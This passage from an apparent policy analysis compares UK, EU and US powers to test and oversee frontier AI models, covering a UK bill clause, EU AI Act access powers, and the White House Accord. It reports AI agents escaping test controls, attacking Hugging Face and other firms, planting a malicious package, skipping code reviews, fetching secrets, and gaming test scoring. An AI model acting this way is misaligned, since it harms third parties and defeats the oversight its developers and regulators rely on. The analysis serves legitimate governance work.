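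Miller's reading fits Narayan's announcement better. Smith may still be right about what officials could do after an incident, because a serious investigation of an agent that had escaped its controls would probably include tests of the underlying model. But if the clause applies only after an incident, it gives nobody a right to test a model before its release, which is what the institute lost in September.

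In all three accounts, the government holds the power. It could ask the institute, which has the specialists, to do the technical work, but the institute would then be assisting whoever was legally in charge of the investigation. None of the accounts suggests that the institute could open an investigation itself.

The clause may cover more than developers. Miller expects the government to question ordinary businesses about what their AI agents did. Smith says developers could be covered by the bill's existing rules on suppliers. If an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier even if it was based abroad. Smith adds that ministers could impose sanctions on companies that did not comply. If the sanctions follow the rest of the bill, they could be large for a company the size of OpenAI or Google, because the fines for serious breaches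 depend on turnover.

The clause seems to do less about near misses than Narayan promised. Miller writes that companies would report these voluntarily, if at all. When HelmGuard began to monitor its own agents, it found them changing colleagues' code and skipping required reviews. One tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. As no incident followed, the clause would not have applied. Miller has a commercial interest in stricter monitoring, but his example is fair, because investigators would do better to learn from an agent's misbehaviour before it does damage.

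Smith also complained that the government had introduced the clause at the last stage where peers could make substantial amendments, leaving about a week to examine it. Her complaint looks justified. When the bill went back to the Commons, Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover. According to Miller, the minister said he might have to write to her.

The bill has been through most of its stages. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page lists a Lords version dated 17 June, so the bill had left the Commons by then. The Lords then added the provisions on AI agents, and MPs have since debated the bill again. Both Houses must agree on one text before it can become law. Telecompaper reports that the government then plans to consult industry and make secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers issue under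 an act. The scope of the clause and the institute's part in using it may depend on these rules.

### What the Commons committee asked for

On 18 November MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), Parliament's most detailed case for compulsion so far. It lists ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks, and the second is a lack of statutory powers for model access. The government had tabled its clause a month earlier, so the committee evidently did not think the clause closed this gap.

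The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls the institute's work "invaluable" but says voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee three things: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when a company and the government disagree about a model's safety. The institute's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 is a clear example of the first. The summer's incidents illustrate the second. OpenAI and Anthropic did disclose them, but one of Anthropic's break-ins dated back to April, and the company found it only when it checked its records in July. A legal duty to report would not have helped before then. The third is harder to illustrate because the institute rarely reveals its advice to companies.

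Narayan gave evidence to MPs on 8 July alongside two other ministers, Kate Dearden and Blair McDougall. The session is recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), published under the committee's earlier name. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence also showed that companies use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them. A developer that sets its own threshold can truthfully say it has never released an unsafe model, so the assurance means little unless outsiders can check both the threshold and the test.

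Former employees questioned the industry's safety culture, describing commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives that can stop staff from raising concerns. The committee wants protected channels for employees, who could tell an institute what a company had left out of the information it shared. Former employees may be more critical than those who stayed, though current staff under such contracts would also find it hard to contradict them.

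The committee's main recommendation is an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute. The regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. According to the Society for Computers & Law, developers with designated high-risk systems would also have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

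These duties would put the burden of proof on the developer. Under the memoranda, the institute gets access to a model only if the company agrees. Under the committee's plan, a company that kept independent evaluators out would have trouble substantiating its claims, and the regulator could delay the launch. A delay may worry a developer more than a fine, because its rivals would keep selling. If the institute were one of the evaluators, it would have a much stronger bargaining position, even though it could not penalize companies itself.

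The committee also wants the safeguards to apply during development. The agents that broke out in the summer were still being tested, so a rule that applied only from release would not have covered them.

Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. The institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce those decisions. The institute would keep the role its founders gave it, but somebody would now be obliged to use its work, an obligation the Ada Lovelace Institute had found missing in July.

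The committee presents the plan as good for growth. Using OECD productivity estimates, it calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and it argues that people will adopt AI faster if they trust it. The £400 billion is the top of a range. The argument about trust is plausible, but the estimate does not support it because it does not show how much of the gain depends on safeguards.

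Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to Labour, the governing party, which makes the report harder to dismiss as an opposition attack. But a select committee can only make recommendations, and the government, which normally replies within two months, seems unlikely to accept them. It had already opposed a single regulator for cyber security and a power to shut systems down, and the regulator the committee proposes would have elements of both. Some MPs want to go much further. In September, Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, introduced a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines by a system's ability to override human authorities and seriously damage national security. Such bills seldom pass without the government's support.

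### Whether developers would become less open

At present a developer can show the institute a flawed model without risking a penalty. If a bad finding could delay a launch, the developer's lawyers would want to check what its engineers told the testers, and the engineers might put less in writing. The institute could then lose informal help, such as its testers' weekly meetings with OpenAI.

Some developers have asked for binding rules, including Anthropic after the Fable dispute. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that OpenAI has also called for mandatory safety requirements on frontier companies, with independent assessments and rules for when development should slow or stop. It notes that OpenAI stands to benefit, because a rich developer can afford expensive compliance more easily than a small rival can. OpenAI may also not support a British law. A company can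 want one national law in the United States and still resent a separate test in every country, as Nick Clegg of Meta did in 2024.

In 2024 the institute's own side expected legislation to have the opposite effect and make it easier to work with more companies. A law and an agreement can also coexist. A company that already cooperates fully would have little reason to change if refusal became illegal, so the power would matter mainly for companies that do not cooperate. This reply is convincing for a simple right of access, but weaker if the findings can stop a launch, because then even a cooperative company has something to lose by being frank. The present level of openness is not a safe baseline either, because in September the institute got no help with Mythos 5.1 under a voluntary system.

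Smith raises a related worry, that developers will release their models later in Britain or not at all. She cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain has no law on frontier models, so such a law can't explain the 7%. The EU has one, as well as other rules for technology companies, and its figure is four points higher. If the whole difference were due to the EU's law on AI, which is unlikely, a similar British law might delay or prevent roughly one more release in 25. That would harm a country that relies on foreign models to find weaknesses in its own networks, but the harm seems bearable.

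### Companies beyond Britain's reach

The committee concedes that most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. The Cabinet Office similarly argued against the kill switch, saying that blocking access in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing a system elsewhere.

British law can cover a company even if its headquarters are abroad. The law firm Travers Smith, in *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, explains that the bill covers companies that provide the relevant services in Britain, wherever they are established. Smith complains that the AI clause reaches too far, to developers anywhere in the world. She and those who think the law too weak could both be right, since Parliament can write a law that applies to every developer but be unable to enforce it against one with no business in Britain.

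The rules on critical suppliers have a similar limit. They apply when a British operator depends on a supplier's product, and no British operator had Mythos 5.1. A regulator might have designated Anthropic because of its other models, but that probably would not have entitled anyone to test a model the company was keeping in the United States.

Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These developers may earn nothing in Britain, which would leave nothing to fine. The institute can still download and test their models without permission. But it can't test them before release, and the committee worries about these models because nobody can recall them afterwards.

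The Cabinet Office's argument against the kill switch is also much weaker against a power to test. Shutting down a model in Britain does little if attackers can run it abroad, but knowing what it can do is useful wherever it runs, as the British warning about Mythos Preview showed in April.

None of this would overcome an American order to withhold a model, so the Commons committee also looks to diplomacy. It wants ministers to publish, within three months, their aims for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, including cooperation on access to models, and to assess the options for a treaty. A treaty covering access could bind the American government as well as the companies if the United States signed it, but that seems improbable under Trump. The committee insists that work on an agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

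### A research body or a regulator

The last objection is that legal powers would make the institute a worse place to do research. A regulator has to treat companies consistently, hear their appeals and defend its decisions in court. Scientists who joined to study models might spend their time on procedure, or leave. The committee takes this risk seriously because it credits the institute's success to its access to talent as well as to voluntary cooperation.

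Parliament could give the institute a legal right to obtain models for testing and leave every decision about their release to someone else. Britain's statistics office already has a similar power, as it can legally compel businesses to answer its surveys but does not regulate them. The institute would have some legal work to do when a company refused, but it would not have to decide what counts as safe.

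The committee proposes putting the enforcement powers in a separate body. This protects the institute's scientists from most of the procedure, but the new regulator would need people who understand frontier models, and it would be hiring from the same small pool as the institute and the developers. Until it had them, it would have to rely on the institute's reports. Developers would know this, so they might be as guarded with the institute as with the regulator. The separation would work better if the regulator could demand models and documents directly and compare them with what the institute had received.

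The government's preference for existing sector regulators has a similar difficulty. An energy regulator knows about power stations but has little experience testing language models. If ministers keep the twelve regulators and give each some responsibility for AI, all twelve will probably turn to the institute for technical advice. The institute would then influence rules in many industries, although developers could still refuse it access to their next model.

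## The European Union: an office with a legal right to test

The European Union has the compulsory access power that Britain and the United States lack. Under its AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand access to a general-purpose AI model for testing and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission acts through its AI Office.

The office also enforces the duties in the Act. Every developer with a general-purpose model on the EU market must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The most advanced models pose a "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm, so their developers must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives chemical and nuclear incidents,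 cyberattacks and loss of control as examples of systemic risk.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office was to work closely with developers to help them comply, according to EUbusiness.

During that year the Commission depended on goodwill almost as much as the British institute did. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its new model GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with officials about Claude Mythos Preview but had not offered access. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, avoided the question of whether officials had asked for access to Mythos. The British institute had already tested that model without any legal power to require access.

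### The four powers

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission ask a developer for the records the Act requires it to keep, and for other information needed to judge whether the developer complies. The Commission doesn't have to find a breach first. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission must state each request's legal basis and purpose, list the information it wants, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect or incomplete answers.

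The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for testing. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, without first asking for documents. Either way, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

An alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, is one reason to start the second kind of evaluation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, which must state the relevant facts and a justification.

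The Commission specified what it could demand in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted in July. Its testers may ask for the model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. They may also inspect and change the model's internal state while using it, and have every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must not leave technical constraints in place that would materially hinder the evaluation.

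Under Article 93, if the Commission finds a problem, it can tell a developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about that risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer may offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine for an intentional or negligent breach of the Act, for ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly, and for obstructing an evaluation. Before it does so, it must send the developer its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and, on request, let the developer see the Commission's file.

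In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the evidence must appear to show a breach. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a similar power for Britain, and the US government used export law to much the same effect against Claude Fable 5.

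### The Code of Practice

The Act states many of its duties broadly. For example, it requires a developer to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how many days of testing that takes or who should do it. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills in such details. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers and other groups, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

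Signing the Code is voluntary. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an article on the start of enforcement, describes it as a way to demonstrate compliance that does not replace the law or exempt anyone from it. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to sign only the chapter on safety and security.

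A company that refuses to sign the Code keeps all its duties under the Act and must show in some other way that it meets them. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects a developer either to have signed or to be complying with the Code's three chapters "another way". If he is right, officials use the Code as a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Those companies may also have received less help, since the office planned to spend the year before enforcement working especially closely with companies that followed the Code.

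The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code much as lawyers interpret a statute, through the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose. It analyses a single commitment, which requires a signatory to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It ends with recommendations and a checklist. A developer would be unwise to treat the Code as mere advice, because the Commission can also fine the developer under the Act.

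The experts who drafted the Code had no power to fine anyone, and their text has weight because the Act backs it. Britain has no comparable law to back the institute's guidance.

### What the office has done with its powers

On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's break-ins by AI agents before making the incidents public. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

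The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, a Saturday, but Mätzler's date of Monday 24 August is more likely. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later said that the office had questioned roughly ten companies with the most advanced models about safety and roughly 20 others about copyright and training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq.

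The safety questions covered model security, evaluation by independent outsiders, and how developers monitor the use of their models after release. With the questions, the office sent guidance on how outsiders should carry out an evaluation because, Virkkunen said, the models had become so advanced that assessing them required great expertise and enough time.

The office headed its requests "Simple request for information", which makes it unclear how binding they were. According to Mondaq, a company may leave a "simple" request unanswered under the Act's separate procedure for certain AI systems built on these models. Neither Mondaq nor Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* mentions such an exception for the models themselves, and Lawfare expects developers that fail to respond to face fines. The German news agency dpa, in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), also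 called the requests binding. The doubt may have made little difference. Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, so few recipients, if any, can have refused to answer.

The office also pressed OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), both had supplied documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Next Web had not independently verified the report, though Virkkunen had told dpa a few days earlier that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. If Euronews is right, this is good evidence for the information claim, because the office decided it needed more than the developers had chosen to show it.

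Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the break-ins. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Article 92 gives her some support because it lets the office question a developer about its internal testing and safeguards before asking for access to a model. But that power could apply only to models already on sale. The exemption is a much stronger defence if no customer could yet use the model than if Europeans were already buying it.

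According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies in November for additional information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

By early December nobody had publicly reported a compelled test, a fine or a refusal. The office may have tested a model without announcing it, since Mondaq expects it to publicise enforcement only in some cases. But in an open letter that Uuk described on 24 November, supporters including the policy organisation The Future Society, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell were still urging the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They would probably have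 known about a major test, or at least heard rumours of one.

### Compulsory and voluntary access compared

The table compares the Commission's powers with what the British institute has obtained by agreement.

| | British institute, by agreement | AI Office, under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Requested in 2023, refused | The Commission can demand them |
| Logs of the tests | Companies agreed in 2023 to keep none | The Commission can have them switched off |
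| Time for testing | Negotiated, sometimes less than a week | The Commission sets the terms of access |
| Models before release | Often, though Mythos 5.1 was withheld | Disputed |
| Penalty for refusing | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Record | 16 models evaluated in the first year | No publicly known compelled test |

On paper, the EU has better terms than the British institute for almost everything except early access, but the institute has far more experience of testing under its agreements. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, which had held its powers for only four months and sent most of its first requests three or four weeks after gaining them.

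The voluntary system is better for early access. The Act's duties apply to developers that place models on the market, but the British institute's work is most useful before release. EUbusiness notes that a developer must notify the AI Office without delay about a model that will be classed as posing a systemic risk. This gives the office early warning of some models but does not involve testing them.

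Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, including the AI Office, although the Commission's powers had taken effect a month before the launch. The Commission may not have asked for access, and Anthropic could have replied that a model unavailable in Europe was not on the European market. Threatening a fine would have run into the same conflict with Washington as a British law, though the EU's larger market would have given its threat more weight.

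Legal power helped more with companies that would never have signed a memorandum. The Commission questioned Chinese developers and reached developers that had stayed out of the AI Office's informal talks.

A binding request may also make a developer more guarded. Mondaq advises companies to give their answers "thorough internal review and verification" before sending them, because a misleading answer can lead to a fine. Such review should make the answers more accurate, but probably less candid than what OpenAI's engineers tell the British testers in their regular meetings. The Act also encourages an informal "structured dialogue" before a request for access, but developers know that the officials in those meetings can fine them.

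A compelled evaluation is also likely to take longer. The office has to consult the AI Board and issue a decision that gives its reasons and a time limit, and it may have to appoint outside experts. The British institute's quick report on Mythos Preview needed none of these steps. The Commission could order interim measures to stop a dangerous model quickly, but it would need evidence of a breach, and testing is one of the main ways to get it.

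### What the office still needs from developers

The office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to an answer from Virkkunen reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A member of the European Parliament had asked her whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules after the disclosures about Mythos. Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. They would have to examine models from about ten advanced developers and also read the replies to information requests.

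The office can hire outside help, and has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, with one part of the contract devoted to evaluating AI agents. Its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Scientific Panel includes some well-known specialists, such as Yoshua Bengio, and most of its members work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

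Before the scientific panel existed, Zenner (2025) worried in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that national quotas would weaken it. Each member state was to have at least one expert, and 80% of members had to come from the EU or four neighbouring countries. He wanted people with direct experience of testing frontier models outside the companies that develop them. The final panel includes some, among them Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research.

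The Commission may find it hard to use such people, however. When it appoints an outside expert to test a model, it must consider whether the expert has had a contract with the model's developer, or with any other developer, in at least the previous 12 months. This is a reasonable safeguard against bias, but outsiders have mostly learned to test frontier models by working with the companies that make them, so the most experienced testers are the most likely to have had such contracts. The rule doesn't exclude them automatically, and the Commission might choose a former contractor over an academic who has never seen an unreleased model.

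The office also still relies on what developers report about themselves. The open letter criticizes the Act for basing its most demanding duties on companies' own declarations, for example about their computing power and test results, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check them. The office has opened a whistleblower tool and a complaints channel for businesses that build products on the models. Either could bring it information that a developer had not chosen to share, as the Commons committee hoped protected channels would do in Britain.

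Developers also influence the EU's rules, but this is less of a problem than it was in Washington, where Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against Trump's order. Companies took part in the consultations on the Code and could refuse to sign it. The legislature had already written the duties behind the Code, so no developer could negotiate its way out of assessing systemic risk altogether.

### Whether the office has reason to hold back

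The British institute's defenders often say that it can be frank with companies because others make the rules. In the EU, the legislature wrote the duties and outside experts drafted the Code, but the AI Office both tests the models and enforces the rules. It therefore lacks the separation between testing and enforcement that defenders of the British model value. If that separation were what kept a tester honest, the AI Office should be more timid than the British institute.

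The evidence so far points mildly the other way. Once it could compel answers, the office reportedly rejected the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had offered, and Virkkunen named both companies. When Google was slow to report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, a British minister declined to say whether the company had kept its promises. The cases differ, since a break-in at another company is much more serious than a late report. Still, a legal right of access gives the office one less reason to hold back, because a developer that dislikes a finding can't lawfully shut it out of a model on the European market.

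The EU also has diplomatic reasons not to fine an American company, because it wants a worldwide agreement on AI and has been trying to persuade Donald Trump to join one. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, called for slower development of frontier AI. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026), the steps she announced were a meeting with the leading companies and joint work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating models. She did not threaten to use the Act. She also seems to have wanted the skills of countries such as Britain, whose institute had tested many more models than the AI Office.

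The Commission's strongest power, taking a model off the market, is also the one that would hurt Europe most. If it banned a leading American model, European businesses and the people who defend their networks would lose it. Virkkunen has said that Europe must build its own models faster so that it does not depend on American and Chinese ones. Until it does, a developer might reasonably doubt that the Commission would impose a ban. A fine is a more credible threat because the model would stay on sale.

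The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic may soon provide a better test. If the companies' answers are again insufficient, Article 92 allows the office to demand access to the models. It could still decide not to, because of a shortage of testers, doubts about the research exemption or fear of a quarrel with Washington. Unless the Commission published its decision, outsiders would find it as hard to identify the reason as they do with the British institute's silences.

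## The White House Accord and state laws: rules made without the institute

Demands for binding rules on American developers grew after AI agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026. In the first case to become public, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. The testing organisation METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

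At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had got into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. One of the models, Mythos 5, had put a malicious package in a public software library, and the package ran on 15 systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that more hacks by agents had emerged by 6 August.

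All these agents escaped from tests. An access agreement gives outside testers access to a model but would not normally let officials watch how a developer runs its agents in-house. An institute could therefore have tested every model thoroughly before release without learning about the break-ins.

### The four layers of the Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It proposes four layers of checks for each company, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* sets out in detail:

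1. Internal controls monitor the company's models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company fixes what they find.

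The first layer applies during training, so it covers the kind of failure that had just happened. However, the auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". If the controls were designed to do too little, the auditor could give a clean report on a dangerous model. Government institutes instead try to find out what the model can do.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticises the Accord's wording. The author used to negotiate agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can legally impose conditions on foreign investments that threaten national security. Those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Accord, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, a statement that the article says nobody could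 ever prove false. The article also argues that nothing in the Accord changes the companies' commercial reasons to keep testing more powerful models. The Accord's closing sentence is somewhat firmer. The signatories write that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it, but they attach no penalty or date.

The Accord uses the word "will" only where the signatories promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. In 2025 the commerce secretary had assigned the US centre to help industry write voluntary standards, among other tasks, but the Accord leaves this work to the companies and gives the centre no role in any of the four layers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also lacks a government-appointed auditor and a common testing method. Microsoft, which had signed an access agreement with the centre in May, did not sign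 the Accord.

Even the promise to meet could create legal risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that competitors who set standards together may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A recognised standards process run by a public body would carry less of this risk because companies that had not signed the accord could also take part.

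### The December deadlines

The companies got their first deadlines on 3 December, when they met members of the administration's AI task force. According to the White House statement in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

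These dates make the Accord easier to check, since a journalist can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. Oddly, though, the auditors are to start work a month before the minimum standards exist. The White House also called the standards "internal", which leaves unclear whether all six companies will have the same ones.

The task force is presumably the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Crowell & Moring list its leaders as the director of national intelligence, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of them is from the Commerce Department, which houses the US centre. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the force has told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility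 will not be tolerated". Congress did not create the force, so any punishment would have to rely on powers that its leaders' agencies already hold.

### The commitments of 2023

President Biden had obtained similar promises in July and September 2023. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI signed in July and Nvidia in September, so xAI was the only one of the Accord's six signatories that had not signed in 2023. The 2023 commitments were more specific in some respects. Companies promised to have their systems tested for security before release, partly by independent experts, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. They intended to keep these promises until regulations on much the same subjects took effect.

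The Accord asks for more internal oversight than the 2023 text, which did not call for a board committee or audits of a company's controls. But it does not mention testing before release or require public reports. Its auditors report to the company's board, whereas a government institute under an access agreement at least tells a government what it found.

Within months of the 2023 commitments, Biden also imposed a binding reporting requirement, which Trump later revoked. The Accord's signatories wrote only that "over time, it may make sense" to turn its steps into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

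### An auditor the developer can dismiss

Under the Accord, each developer chooses its external auditor, and presumably pays it and can replace it. An auditor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to avoid findings that the company dislikes, just as an institute may if it wants to keep its access. The auditor's position is weaker in one way, because it loses income if it loses the contract, while an institute that loses access keeps its budget. The auditor may also have more lenient competitors, whereas a government has only one institute.

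However, an auditor may see more than the institute. Under the Accord, the auditor examines how the controls run in practice, which takes it inside the company, where the summer's break-ins began. A contract could also guarantee the auditor access for a fixed period, while a company can withdraw from a memorandum at any time.

The fourth layer might protect the auditor if the board's committee decided whom to hire and dismiss, because the managers responsible for a model could not then remove a critic. Public companies in the United States choose their financial auditors this way. However, the Accord only has the committee "oversee and receive reports from" the auditors and does not mention hiring. Financial audits are also required by law, and a regulator inspects the firms that carry them out, but the Accord provides for neither a legal requirement nor a regulator.

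Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said on a panel in December that his colleagues were debating mandatory audits and looking for ways to keep auditors independent of the companies that hire and pay them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, said on the same panel that lawmakers first had to define what an audit would measure. He has an interest in delay, but he is right that an auditor with no agreed measure can be lenient without anyone noticing.

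### The case for the Accord

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a "significant positive step" that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to audits and internal controls (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). His praise is weak evidence of the Accord's value because he signed it. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank with less at stake, welcomed the Accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left some questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

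The best argument for the Accord is speed. The companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, whereas California will not bar unregistered auditors until 2029. Meta also signed the Accord after refusing to sign the EU's Code of Practice, though it may have done so because the Accord's terms were less demanding.

Another argument is that the promises have some force because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company for breaking them. The FTC enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices and has often used it against companies that broke their own published privacy policies. If a developer tells the public that an independent auditor checks its controls, and no auditor does, it may have deceived its customers. The Accord supports this argument, since the signatories wrote that their aim was to build "trust with customers and the public".

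The argument works best for the December promises, because whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date is a matter of fact, whereas a company can't breach a statement of belief about what companies should do. But the December statement came from the White House, so a company could say it had never made the promise to its customers. The FTC also can't normally fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. A rule that punishes only broken promises also gives developers a reason to make vague promises or none.

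The FTC also might not want to bring such a case. Its chair helps to lead the task force that is negotiating the Accord's details with the companies, which could make him either better informed or reluctant to admit that the Accord had failed. The agency has been willing to investigate developers without the Accord, however. Axios reported that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs since before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, when the Accord did not yet exist.

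### What the state laws require

California already had a binding law on the subject. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, the bill OpenAI opposed in 2024, because it set strict standards based on a model's size, regardless of whether the model was used in high-risk settings. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning over $500 million a year. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, the main duties are to publish a safety framework, report certain critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. Large developers must also follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can sue those that don't for up to $1 million per violation.

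On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, both about auditors. From 2029, AB 1405 forbids anyone to sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering with the state. A covered audit assesses controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they also may not negotiate for a job with the company while auditing it, and the public can report their misconduct.

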